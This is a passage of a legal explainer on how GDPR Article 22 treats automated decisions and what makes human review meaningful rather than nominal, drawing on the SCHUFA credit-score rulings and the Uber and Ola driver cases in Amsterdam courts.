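# Nominal and meaningful human involvement in automated decisions under European law

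## What the law means by a solely automated decision

Banks, employers, public offices and online platforms use software to assess whether an applicant will repay a loan, which candidates deserve an interview, or whether a driver's account shows signs of fraud. In some organisations the software's output takes effect directly. In others an employee receives it and makes the decision, or at least signs it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that a machine takes alone. Decisions in which a person takes part fall only under its general rules, so whether the restriction applies depends on what counts as taking part.

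The restriction in Article 22 binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data and is therefore responsible for the decision. Public data protection authorities, such as the CNIL in France and the AP in the Netherlands, enforce the restriction. Many of these decisions rest on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as reliability or creditworthiness. But a decision can be automated without profiling, as when a speeding fine follows automatically from a camera image.

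### The rule, its exceptions and its safeguards

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies under three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Lee Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, argued for a broad reading of the term in the predecessor to Article 22. On his reading, an output can be a decision even if the organisation labels it "advice" or a "plan", but it must bind its maker to some degree, so that the maker is likely to act on it.

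The main guidance on how serious the effect must be is the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which the EU's data protection authorities issued jointly and revised in February 2018. A legal effect changes someone's rights or status, for example by cancelling a contract, denying a housing benefit or refusing entry to a country. Decisions on credit, health services, jobs and university places can have similarly significant effects. An advertisement for a fashion shop normally falls below the threshold, but repeated advertisements for high-interest loans may reach it if they are aimed at someone in financial difficulty.

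Article 22(2) then allows solely automated decisions in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

The Working Party reads "necessary" strictly, so the contract exception is not available if the controller could reach the same goal effectively by less intrusive means. An employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post might meet this test if it automated the first sift, though an employer with forty presumably would not.

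A controller that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a statute authorises the decision, the statute itself must contain safeguards. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, also require explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Separate articles of the GDPR require the controller to tell people that it makes solely automated decisions, give them meaningful information about the logic involved, and explain the likely consequences.

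Lawyers have disagreed about whether Article 22 is a ban or only a right that people must invoke. Article 22 uses the word "right", but the Working Party treats it as a general prohibition that applies whether or not the person does anything. Its best argument is that an exception for people who have consented would make little sense if Article 22 were merely a right to object, since nobody can object and consent to the same processing. Christian Djeffal (2020) explains in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* that the dispute matters in practice because controllers run a much smaller risk if enforcement depends on individuals acting, and some may take the chance that nobody will.

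In the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws, the European Commission proposed to move away from Article 22's general ban and make automated decisions easier. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, criticised the change. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop it, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026 and will next negotiate with the other EU institutions, as Lexie White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The existing wording of Article 22 remains in force until those talks produce a law.

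### A human before the decision, or after it

A human can enter the process at two points, with quite different legal results. Suppose a bank takes loan applications online. Its software scores each application and recommends refusing those below a certain score.

If a loan officer reads the score, the payslips and the applicant's account of an old missed payment, and then decides, the decision is not solely automated, even though the score is. Article 22 therefore does not apply, and the bank needs none of the three exceptions. The Working Party uses almost the same example, in which a human decides whether to grant a loan with the help of a machine-made profile.

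If the bank connects the same software directly to its email system, so that a low score sends out a refusal within seconds, the decision falls under Article 22, even though the model hasn't changed. The bank may then take the decision only if it can show, for instance, that automation is necessary for the contract or that the applicant explicitly consented. If it can, a refused applicant may still ask for a person to look at the case again, which is called review on request.

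A refusal made solely by automated means remains so even if the applicant can ask for a human to review it later. The right to human intervention is a condition for taking solely automated decisions lawfully, and that condition would never apply if merely offering a later review took a decision outside Article 22. The Working Party therefore looks for an assessment that is both meaningful and "prior". An officer who assesses cases beforehand sees every file, including those of people who would never complain, whereas later review covers only people who knew they could ask and did, and it happens after the refusal has taken effect.

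The person involved must meet nearly the same requirements at both points. A reviewer who acts on request must have the authority and capability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new the applicant has sent.

### Where the word "solely" comes from

Djeffal traces the idea of a solely automated decision to a French statute of 1978, passed after a scandal over SAFARI, a government plan to link its files on citizens through a single identifier. The statute barred public authorities and private bodies from assessing human behaviour solely on the basis of an automated profile. For court judgments it left out the word "sole", so judges could not use such a profile as a basis at all. The parliamentary report behind the statute warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer".

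The EU took up the rule in Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor. It covered decisions with legal or significant effects that were based solely on automated processing intended to evaluate personal aspects, such as performance at work, creditworthiness or conduct. The GDPR kept the word "solely" but removed the requirement that the processing evaluate personal aspects. It also added consent as an exception and made human intervention a minimum safeguard, whereas the directive had mentioned only arrangements for people to put their point of view.

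The word "solely" fit the rule's purpose awkwardly from the start. When the Commission explained its draft of the directive in 1992, it worried that a machine's output has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Read literally, "solely" doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when no human is involved in the decision.

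Bygrave saw that a literal reading would also keep the rule from ever applying, because people write the programs and so no decision is wholly the work of a machine. He therefore proposed a relative reading, under which a decision is solely automated when no person actively exercises real influence on its outcome. A decision can then carry an employee's name and still be solely automated, if no one actively assessed the machine's result before it became official.

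The European Parliament's 2014 version of the GDPR would have required that profiling with serious effects not be based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and that it include human assessment. The final compromise dropped both "predominantly" and the general duty of human assessment. This history strongly suggests that the legislature chose to leave decisions that rely heavily on automated processing outside the rule, provided that a person really makes them, though it did not specify what that requires.

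### What the 2018 guidelines ask of the human

The Working Party, the advisory body of EU data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, supplied the missing test in its guidelines. These do not bind courts, but they remain the usual starting point.

Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on automated decision-making and profiling, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR "by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies machine-made profiles to people and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The person who carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

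Under these criteria, several common arrangements at the bank do not count as meaningful human involvement. A junior employee who needs a manager's permission to depart from the score, and never gets it, lacks authority. An employee who can depart from the score but has no training in lending lacks competence. An officer whose screen shows the score and a "confirm" button, but not the application, cannot consider the relevant data. In each case a person acts before the refusal goes out, but their presence does not take the decision outside Article 22. Their involvement is nominal, often called rubber-stamping, because it exists on paper and has no real influence on the outcome. Meaningful human involvement requires someone with the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome, who considers the case before the decision takes effect.

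The Working Party's list omits time, which a reviewer also needs, because an officer who meets every other requirement still cannot consider much in eight seconds per file. The guidelines also set no figure for how often a reviewer should disagree with the machine. "Actual influence" could mean that the reviewer assesses each case or that the reviewer changes some outcomes. An officer might study every file and agree with the score every time, or overturn one refusal in fifty on a whim without assessing anything. The emphasis on relevant data suggests that the Working Party cared about the quality of the assessment. However, an inspector will find it much easier to count changed outcomes (the override rate) than to establish how carefully an officer considered each file. Britain and California have since written their own tests.

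Not every scholar accepts that a decision remains solely automated when the human involved has no real influence on it. Djeffal records an opposing view, which stresses that the human alone is accountable even when their contribution is purely formal. This view offers certainty because it is easy to find a signature and hold the person who signed responsible. However, it would let any organisation avoid Article 22 by having someone formally sign off on its automated decisions.

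### Why a nominal reviewer is attractive

The guidelines themselves describe a way for controllers to avoid the rules on solely automated decisions. They say that an organisation that wants to take high-impact decisions automatically, but cannot rely on consent, a contract or a statute, should not proceed. It may, however, redesign the process by "significantly increasing the level of human intervention", so that the decision is no longer fully automated. This is sound advice, and following it would improve the process for many applicants, but it also shows controllers that adding a reviewer can take a decision outside those rules.

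Once a decision is outside Article 22, the bank no longer needs one of the three exceptions. It does not have to offer human intervention or a way to contest the refusal under Article 22(3), and the special restriction on sensitive data in automated decisions no longer applies. The bank also has no specific duty to explain the system's logic, though the Working Party calls doing so "good practice." It still needs a lawful basis for using the data and must treat people fairly. It must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks, when it systematically profiles people and bases serious decisions on the results.

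The bank may be tempted to make human review nominal because it then needs far fewer staff. If it receives 1,000 applications a day, reviewing each for twenty minutes takes about 333 hours, or some forty-two officers working eight-hour days. At ten seconds each, one officer can finish in under three hours. In both cases an officer sees every application before the decision, and the refusal letters look identical. Only the twenty-minute review plausibly meets the guidelines, but the ten-second review gives the bank the same legal advantages as long as nobody checks.

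An applicant is badly placed to check whether human involvement was meaningful. Applicants who are told that a machine refused them can demand human intervention, but those refused after a ten-second human confirmation are told that a person decided, and so have no obvious reason to invoke Article 22. If nobody challenges the bank's description, the second group ends up with less protection, although the machine determined the outcome in both cases. The Working Party asks controllers to record in the impact assessment how much human involvement there is and at what stage. An authority can compare this record with practice, but it is the controller's own account, and the GDPR does not require the controller to publish it.

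### Decisions made in several stages

Even conscientious review leaves some problems unsolved, because many decisions pass through a series of automated and manual steps. In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale identified five complications in applying Article 22 to such processes. In the abstract of a 2020 talk on their work at the University of Cambridge, Binns described three typical roles for automation: supporting a decision, sorting cases for different treatment, and consolidating human decisions. He wrote that the ambiguities would remain even if everyone agreed on a full definition of meaningful human input.

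Suppose a bank automatically approves applicants with high scores and refuses those with low scores, but sends the rest to experienced officers with full authority over the decision. The process as a whole involves plenty of human judgement, but the people with low scores receive none of it. Binns and Veale call this selective automation. A controller that describes its review in general terms can easily conceal it, perhaps without realising.

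An instant approval from the same bank may do an applicant no harm, while an instant refusal may do a good deal, so it matters whether significance depends on potential or actual effects. If potential effects count, Article 22 covers every automatic outcome. If only actual effects count, the bank cannot know whether the rule applies to a particular person until the software has run, yet it must inform people about automated decisions when it collects their data.

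Early automation can also determine an outcome before a person is involved. When software ranks 500 job applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the top thirty, the recruiter may have all the authority and competence that the guidelines require, but this doesn't help the other 470. Binns and Veale warn more generally that focusing on the last step distracts from the earlier ones. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed their article for Jotwell in 2022, gives the example of software that estimates how much a customer is willing to pay. Such estimates can inform decisions on insurance, housing or credit and still fall outside Article 22 because a person makes the final decision, however strongly the estimate influenced it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act avoids part of this difficulty by requiring human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, whether or not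 the final decision is solely automated.

Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can produce clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic cases. They may be too pessimistic about sorting, since an authority could check, for each group, whether anyone able to change the outcome saw the case in time. Their doubt seems more justified for the remaining complication, which is identifying which step in a chain is the decision. If one company calculates a credit score and another company's employee turns down the customer because of it, the decision might be the refusal or the earlier score. The Court of Justice of the EU had to choose between those answers in the SCHUFA case.

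## The SCHUFA credit score ruling

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, tells banks, online shops and other companies how likely their customers are to pay. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (Case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union held on 7 December 2023 that a SCHUFA score can itself be the automated decision, even though the bank turns the customer down. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) noted that this was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22. An employee who weighs up a refusal before signing it can therefore still be too late, because software at another company has already made the decision that counts in law.

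### The refused loan

A lender turned down a woman known in the judgment as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined how it calculates scores. It refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that it only supplies information and that its customers make the decisions about contracts.

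The score is a probability. SCHUFA assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes the person will behave as the group has. If 86 out of 100 such people repaid their debts, a new member of the group would score about 86 per cent, regardless of that person's intentions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. The court doubted SCHUFA's account of who decides, because it thought the score normally determines whether a lender will offer a contract and on what terms. In October 2021 it asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score is itself a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result, a phrase that has since become the test.

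SCHUFA's defence had some merit. A score binds nobody, and the lender bears the loss if the borrower defaults. Even under Bygrave's broad reading of "decision", an output had to bind its maker to some degree, and SCHUFA never acts on its own scores.

### The Court's reasoning

The Court of Justice considered the three conditions of Article 22 in turn, beginning with the meaning of "decision". According to the GDPR's preamble, a decision "may include a measure", and its examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The Court concluded that the concept is broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation.

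The Court then found, in a single paragraph, that the decision was based solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring is profiling, and the Court treated this as sufficient. Profiling does not always make a decision solely automated, since a loan officer can use a profile and still make the decision herself. But the Court had already treated the score itself as the decision, and software alone produces the score.

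On the third condition, a legal or similarly significant effect, the Court of Justice relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. It inferred that the score plays a "determining role" and affects the applicant at least significantly.

The Court then considered what would happen if the score counted only as preparation and the bank's refusal as the decision. SCHUFA would need none of the exceptions in Article 22 and would owe none of the safeguards. An applicant who asked SCHUFA about the logic of the score would learn nothing, because SCHUFA would have taken no automated decision. The bank might owe an explanation, but it generally doesn't know how the score was calculated. The Court read "decision" broadly partly to prevent companies from circumventing Article 22 by dividing the calculation and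 the refusal between them.

The Court held that a credit agency takes an automated decision when it calculates a value for a person's ability to pay and a third party draws strongly on that value to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which settled the older dispute in favour of the data protection authorities.

### The person at the bank

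The Court of Justice did not examine the loan officer's role, which is where an inspector applying the Working Party's guidelines would start. The judgment contains no finding about who handled OQ's application at the lender, or whether anyone did. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explained that human involvement did not help banks because the humans followed the score for almost all credit decisions.

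The officer still matters, but now because her conduct helps to determine whether the bank draws strongly on the score. If she reads the payslips and bank statements of every applicant with a low score and lends to a third of them, the score is one piece of evidence among several, and SCHUFA's calculation probably falls outside Article 22. If she lends to only one in two hundred, the facts look much like those in the Wiesbaden case, and the fact that she spent half an hour on each file would not obviously help SCHUFA.

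As a result, the habits of the bank's officer determine whether SCHUFA needs an exception, must provide safeguards and owes an explanation, even though SCHUFA can't watch her work. The Court did not decide whether the bank's refusal is a second automated decision. It mentioned the possibility only to show that, even then, the bank could not explain the score.

The ruling also restores part of what the legislature removed when it dropped the European Parliament's words "or predominantly". If an officer issues a refusal after drawing strongly on a score, the refusal is at most predominantly automated. The Court did not discuss this legislative history. It avoided the problem by applying "solely" to the score and asking only how much the refusal depended on it.

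### No threshold

The phrase "almost all cases" comes from the Wiesbaden court's finding about banks. The Court of Justice did not set that or any other figure as a minimum. The translation adds to the uncertainty. German was the language of the case, and in the German text the third party's choice must depend *maßgeblich* on the score, which is closer to "decisively" than to the English version's "strongly". A lender that gives the score 40 per cent of the weight in its assessment arguably draws strongly on it, but many of its refusals may not depend decisively on it.

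A refusal rate alone cannot show how much a bank relies on a credit score. A bank might refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its officers may stop reading once they see the score, or they may read everything and find that 90 of the 95 have too little income for the loan and would have been refused without any score. To tell these cases apart, one would have to look at applicants whose scores and circumstances conflict, such as someone with a low score and a secure, well-paid job.

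The lack of a threshold was central to OLG München's *Keine Unterlassungs- und Schadensersatzansprüche wegen automatisierter Bonitätsscoreermittlung durch Wirtschaftsauskunftei* (2025), an order in which Munich's higher regional court said it intended to dismiss a consumer's appeal. The Munich court pointed out that the Court of Justice had never examined how lenders use scores, because the question from Wiesbaden assumed that lenders rely strongly on them. National courts therefore had to check in every case whether they do. In the Munich court's view, the test was whether the person deciding still has a choice or some discretion, or whether considerations other than the score can influence the outcome.

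This test is too easy for a lender to pass. Almost every loan officer has some discretion on paper, and factors other than the score can almost always play a part. The Wiesbaden court's finding concerned what banks actually do with low scores, regardless of what their employees are allowed to do. The Munich court was more persuasive when it observed that the agency also sends lenders the underlying data, and that a record of serious defaults may be reason enough to refuse a loan.

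The Munich court also doubted that every use of a score has a significant effect. An online shop that receives a poor score will usually still sell to the customer, but only if the customer pays in advance. The court did not regard this as a significant effect, because the customer loses only a favour to which nobody is entitled.

### Scoring and deciding in one organisation

Many banks calculate their own scores, and employers and public offices use tools that rank or flag people for their own staff. It is disputed whether the ruling covers these scores and tools.

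Much of the Court's reasoning suggests that the ruling does not extend to a bank that calculates its own scores. The Court stressed that three parties were involved, and it feared a gap in legal protection because one company knows how the score works while another sends the refusal. A bank that does both has all the information and can't shift responsibility to anyone else. OLG München likewise read the broad concept of "decision" as a response to outsourcing.

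On the other hand, the Court had derived its broad meaning of "decision" from the wording and the preamble before it mentioned any gap. That part of the argument does not depend on how many companies are involved. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner applied the reasoning to artificial intelligence more generally. According to DataGuidance, the commissioner noted that AI systems, like credit agencies, often do preparatory work for a decision, and that their suggestions could themselves count as decisions if they play a significant role. Such a rule would make little sense if it covered only software from outside suppliers.

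Whether the ruling covers scores that a bank calculates itself makes no difference if the employee approves the score's result without examining the file, since the Working Party's guidelines already treat such a decision as solely automated. It matters when the employee does examine the file but nearly always follows the score. Article 22 then protects the applicant if an outside agency supplied the score, but may not if the bank's own computer produced it, even though the employee worked in the same way. The Court's concern about circumvention doesn't justify that difference very well, because a bank could escape the ruling by calculating the score itself. But extending the ruling to internal scores would bring many ordinary office tools under the prohibition, and nothing in the judgment suggests that the Court considered this.

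### Who has to prove what the bank did

Consumers began to sue SCHUFA in Germany's civil courts, and most of these cases depended on what the claimants could prove. An applicant knows that the bank refused the loan, but not what its employee looked at. SCHUFA argued that claimants had to show that a particular company had relied decisively on the score for a particular contract.

LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court judgment from April, rejected that argument. The claimant had applied for several consumer loans of around €2,500 to €3,000 and been refused each time. The judge went through the list of SCHUFA's transmissions with her, entry by entry, and believed her account. The court presumed that SCHUFA's scores matter to companies' decisions because companies pay for them. It thought that individual review of an application after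 a bad score was highly unusual in mass business, but accepted that lenders probably weigh more factors when large sums are involved.

SCHUFA could have rebutted the presumption. It said its contracts barred customers from processing scores further by automated means, but it offered no evidence of how those customers actually made their decisions. The court awarded the claimant €3,000 for the feeling of powerlessness she had described, but acknowledged that she might not have got the loans under a lawful procedure either.

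OLG München took the opposite view five months later. It expected the claimant to describe a specific refusal and prove that it rested on the score, for instance by calling the bank employee as a witness. It also thought an agency could stay outside Article 22 by having its customers promise to give real weight to other factors. OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) took a similar view in January, holding that creating or sending a score is not enough for Article 22 to apply if a third party then acts on its own responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's ruling, since a bank that refuses a loan always acts on its own responsibility in some sense.

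Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, resolved the conflict on 21 October 2026. Pfitzer (2026) explains in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* that the claimant had received a table of the scores SCHUFA had sent out about him over twelve months. For enquiries from the same bank, his supposed probability of paying ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and SCHUFA gave no reason for the variation. The higher regional court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to explain more and considered it irrelevant whether any score had harmed him.

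The Bundesgerichtshof set that judgment aside and sent the case back to Dresden. It agreed that calculating a score is a decision and that SCHUFA makes it by automated means. But it held that the score affects a person significantly only if a third party draws strongly on it. Binns and Veale had asked whether potential effects are enough for Article 22. For credit scores in Germany, the effects must now be actual. This may exclude SCHUFA's "base score", which the company says it calculates only to inform the person concerned.

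However, the court sided with consumers on proof. A claimant need only show that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that an unfavourable decision about a contract soon followed. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. The judges expressly departed from the stricter approach of six appeal courts, including Munich's. They were also not persuaded by the argument that banking law obliges banks to assess creditworthiness themselves, because such a duty does not show how much weight banks give the score in practice.

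By the same logic, a clause in SCHUFA's contracts should not be enough to rebut the presumption, because a promise to consider other factors is no better evidence than a statutory duty to do so. SCHUFA would probably need material from the bank, such as an officer's notes or figures showing how often the bank lends to people with similar scores. The presumption will sometimes be wrong, since a bank may refuse a loan for reasons unrelated to the score. But SCHUFA has contracts with the banks and can ask them for evidence, whereas an applicant who asks usually won't get it.

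### Whether SCHUFA may score at all

If the score is an automated decision, SCHUFA needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). Consent played no part in the Bayreuth case, and LG Bayreuth rejected the contract exception in one sentence because SCHUFA had no contract with the claimant. It did not discuss whether a contract between the claimant and the bank, which is also a controller, could satisfy the exception. The remaining exception was for scoring authorised by statute.

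The only statute that might have authorised SCHUFA's scoring was Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which set conditions for using scores. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it because it regulated the use of a score and not its calculation. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether Section 31 was a valid basis, but warned that without a valid statute SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and in breach of the GDPR's prohibition on solely automated decisions. It added that any such statute must contain safeguards, including human intervention, and must respect the GDPR's general principles and grounds for processing data.

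German courts have disagreed about Section 31. LG Bayreuth held that it authorises nothing. OLG München did not need to settle the question, but thought that if calculating a score counts as making a decision, it can also count as using the score. The Bundesgerichtshof could leave the question open because a person's right to an explanation does not depend on whether the automated decision was lawful.

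The German government drafted a new provision, Section 37a, in response to the ruling, but the parliament elected in 2021 never voted on it. A new scoring provision with the same number has now become law, and *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) gives 20 November 2026 as the date it takes effect. The new provision will have to meet the conditions that the Court of Justice set for Section 31.

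LG Bayreuth found that SCHUFA let people correct or delete the data behind a score, but had no procedure for an employee to intervene in the calculation. It is not obvious what such an employee should do. She could discover that a default belongs to somebody else, or learn that a customer missed a payment while in hospital. But she could hardly adjust a group statistic for one person's circumstances without abandoning the method that produced it. The bank's loan officer is better placed to consider those circumstances, but under the ruling the officer acts after the decision has been made.

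### The explanation SCHUFA owes

A second judgment, Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, of 27 February 2025, concerned the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the company making such an assessment must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. The customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. According to Pfitzer's summary, the company need not hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. It cannot refuse to explain simply by invoking trade secrets, because a court or data protection authority must weigh them against the customer's interests.

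The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. LG Bayreuth accordingly ordered SCHUFA to state, for each item of data, what the score would have been without it. Suppose an applicant scores 70 per cent, and would have scored 71 without her three changes of address but 90 without an unpaid phone bill. She can see that the unpaid bill lowered her score far more than the address changes did, without the formula being revealed in much detail to competitors.

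The method is known to miss some items that affect the score. If either of two unpaid bills is enough on its own to lower the score, leaving out just one changes nothing, so both would look harmless. The court therefore required SCHUFA to group similar items and show the effect of leaving them out together.

OQ's own case ended in Wiesbaden on 19 November 2025, seven years after her complaint. Her score had been 85.96 per cent, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. That score implies that about one in seven comparable people would fail to pay. The court held that SCHUFA's general description was inadequate and that the company owed her an individual account of how it had used her data. It also obliged Hesse's data protection commissioner to take action against SCHUFA but left the choice of measure to the commissioner, according to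 a summary by the regional chamber of commerce IHK Saarland.

The Bundesgerichtshof's requirements are similar. Where an automated decision exists, SCHUFA must explain how it weights the types of data against each other and how it arrives at the mark, between "++" and "–", that it gives each type. Listing the types with their marks was not enough. SCHUFA must also address obvious discrepancies, such as widely differing scores for the same bank, but it does not have to show that its model is scientifically sound.

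SCHUFA presented the October 2026 judgments as a success. Hubrig agrees that the company won something important, because people must now lose out on a loan or a flat before they can demand a detailed explanation of how the system assesses them. Hubrig calls this a fatal change of course, since it turns a right to control one's data into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. The criticism is fair with regard to prevention, but the restriction follows fairly directly from the "draws strongly" test, under which a score that nobody has used is not yet a decision with significant effects.

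Since spring 2026, SCHUFA has been gradually replacing the disputed model with a new score based on twelve criteria, which it advertises as more transparent. Even a perfectly clear score would explain only SCHUFA's part in a loan refusal. An applicant who wants to know whether the loan officer looked at anything else still has to ask the bank.

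## The Uber and Ola drivers in the Amsterdam courts

Uber's defence depended on the people involved in its decisions, so judges in Amsterdam had to look at their role more closely than the courts in the SCHUFA cases, which learned almost nothing about the bank employees who refused the loans. Uber and its Indian-owned competitor Ola run apps that match passengers with drivers. When Uber concluded that a driver had committed fraud, it could permanently block the driver's account, which is known as deactivation. Uber said that members of a specialist team made that decision. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in March 2021, but two years later the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not substantiated it for three of four drivers.

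Most of the drivers worked in Britain. They sued in Amsterdam because both companies control driver data from the Netherlands, according to their union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data, supported the union. James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, who led the cases decided in March 2021, had won a case in the UK Supreme Court weeks earlier, as UK Human Rights Blog (2021) noted.

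### The default judgment of February 2021

The drivers first won on 24 February 2021, in a case that Uber did not defend. The Amsterdam District Court declared that Uber had taken solely automated decisions about six drivers it accused of fraud, and annulled those decisions. *Big data, artificiële intelligentie & AVG* (Zwenne, 2022) quotes both orders. The court also ordered Uber to reinstate the six and pay €150,000 in fines and compensation, according to ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021).

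The judgment is weak evidence of how Uber worked, because Uber did not appear and the judge never heard its version. When a defendant stays away, a Dutch civil court normally grants the claim unless it appears unlawful or unfounded. The orders, as translated in UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), annul decisions about alleged breaches of Uber's terms "and/or" alleged fraud "and/or" the end of the contract "and/or" the deactivation. If the court had examined the six dismissals separately, it would probably have said which of these applied to each driver.

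Uber told ITV News in April that it had learned of the case only the week before, and blamed the union's lawyers for not following the proper procedure. It said it would contest the judgment. The courts examined Uber's human review in separate proceedings, in which Uber did appear.

### Uber's account of its risk team

On 11 March 2021, fifteen days after the default judgment, the same court ruled on three contested cases. In one of them, four drivers challenged their deactivation for fraud, and Uber described its procedure to the court. Zwenne (2023), in *Profilering en geautomatiseerde besluitvorming, andere rechten van betrokkenen, en transparantie*, quotes the description from the judgment. It has four steps:

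1. Software looks for activity that may be fraudulent and raises a signal.
2. Depending on how serious the activity is or how long it has lasted, the driver receives a warning or an employee of Uber's risk team opens an investigation.
3. The employee follows internal protocols that list indicators of different kinds of fraud. She must analyse the signals and the surrounding facts to confirm or rule out fraud, and may also consider facts that her own knowledge and experience suggest are relevant.
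4. If she finds a consistent pattern of fraud, the team can deactivate the account, but only if two employees agree. If they reach conflicting conclusions, a third investigates.

The software was called ERAF and applied dozens of rules, according to *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's analysis of the later appeal. The risk team worked in Krakow, Poland.

As described, this is a good procedure, because the employees have the authority to rule out fraud and they look beyond the software's signal. The 2018 guidelines on automated decisions do not even require a second reviewer. But the benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether the two judge independently. Suppose each employee wrongly confirms one false alarm in five. With a single reviewer, twenty in a hundred wrongly flagged drivers lose their accounts. With two reviewers and a third who settles disagreements, all judging independently,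 the number falls to about ten. If all three apply the same checklist to the same data, however, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the number stays close to twenty.

The court accepted Uber's explanation without testing it, because the drivers had not contested it and Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements as proven (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *The Ola & Uber judgments*). According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, the unanimous decision of two employees after an investigation counted as meaningful human intervention. Article 22 therefore did not apply to the deactivations, and Uber did not have to explain the logic of its software.

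Gellert and his co-authors considered the case clear-cut because a whole team had taken the decisions, which seems too generous to Uber. Several people can confirm a machine's output as mechanically as one person can. The court had a description of the procedure but no evidence that anyone had followed it for these four drivers. The drivers could not easily contest the description either, because they had never dealt with the people in it.

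### Temporary blocks and automatic deductions

Uber's own explanation showed that a fraud signal automatically blocked the driver's access to the app until the driver contacted an employee. The court assumed that no human was involved in imposing this block, but found that it fell outside Article 22 because it had no long-term or permanent effect and so did not affect the driver significantly.

This conclusion is open to doubt, and Zwenne put a question mark beside it on his slides. The length of the block depended on how soon the driver reached an employee. A driver blocked on Friday evening who reached one on Monday would have lost a weekend's income, which for many drivers is a large part of the week's. The Dutch data protection authority later examined automatic suspensions in the case that led to its 2026 fine on Uber.

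In the case against Ola, the court did find a solely automated decision. Ola's system deducted money from drivers' earnings for rides it classified as invalid. The court held that this affected drivers significantly because it changed what they were entitled to under their contract with Ola. Ola had to tell them the main criteria and their role in the decision, so that drivers could check whether it was correct and lawful. Anton Ekker, the drivers' lawyer, said that to his knowledge no court had previously found workers subject to automated decisions under Article 22. Gellert and his co-authors believed it was also the first time a court in Europe had recognised a right to an explanation of such decisions under the GDPR.

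The court accepted other systems, including Ola's earnings profiles, irregularity detection and trip allocation and Uber's matching of drivers with passengers, because the drivers had not shown that these affected them seriously enough. The drivers wanted the information partly to prove that they were employees, since closer control by software made the relationship look more like employment. Both companies called this an abuse of data protection rights, but the court disagreed, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*.

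Vice reported that Worker Info Exchange and the union were considering an appeal because they believed the rulings unfairly placed the burden of proof on workers. This criticism had force in the deactivation case, since the facts that would have settled the matter were with Uber in Krakow.

### What the appeal court found missing

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three judgments on 4 April 2023. ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793 concerned the four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. In number 796, six drivers sought data from Uber, including information on how it allocates and prices rides. In number 804, three drivers made similar requests to Ola.

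The case numbers are easy to confuse. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary labels the deactivation case 796. It first explains why the court rejected Uber's account of human review, but ends by stating that every case involved meaningful human intervention. The District Court reached that conclusion in 2021, and the appeal court overturned it for three of the drivers.

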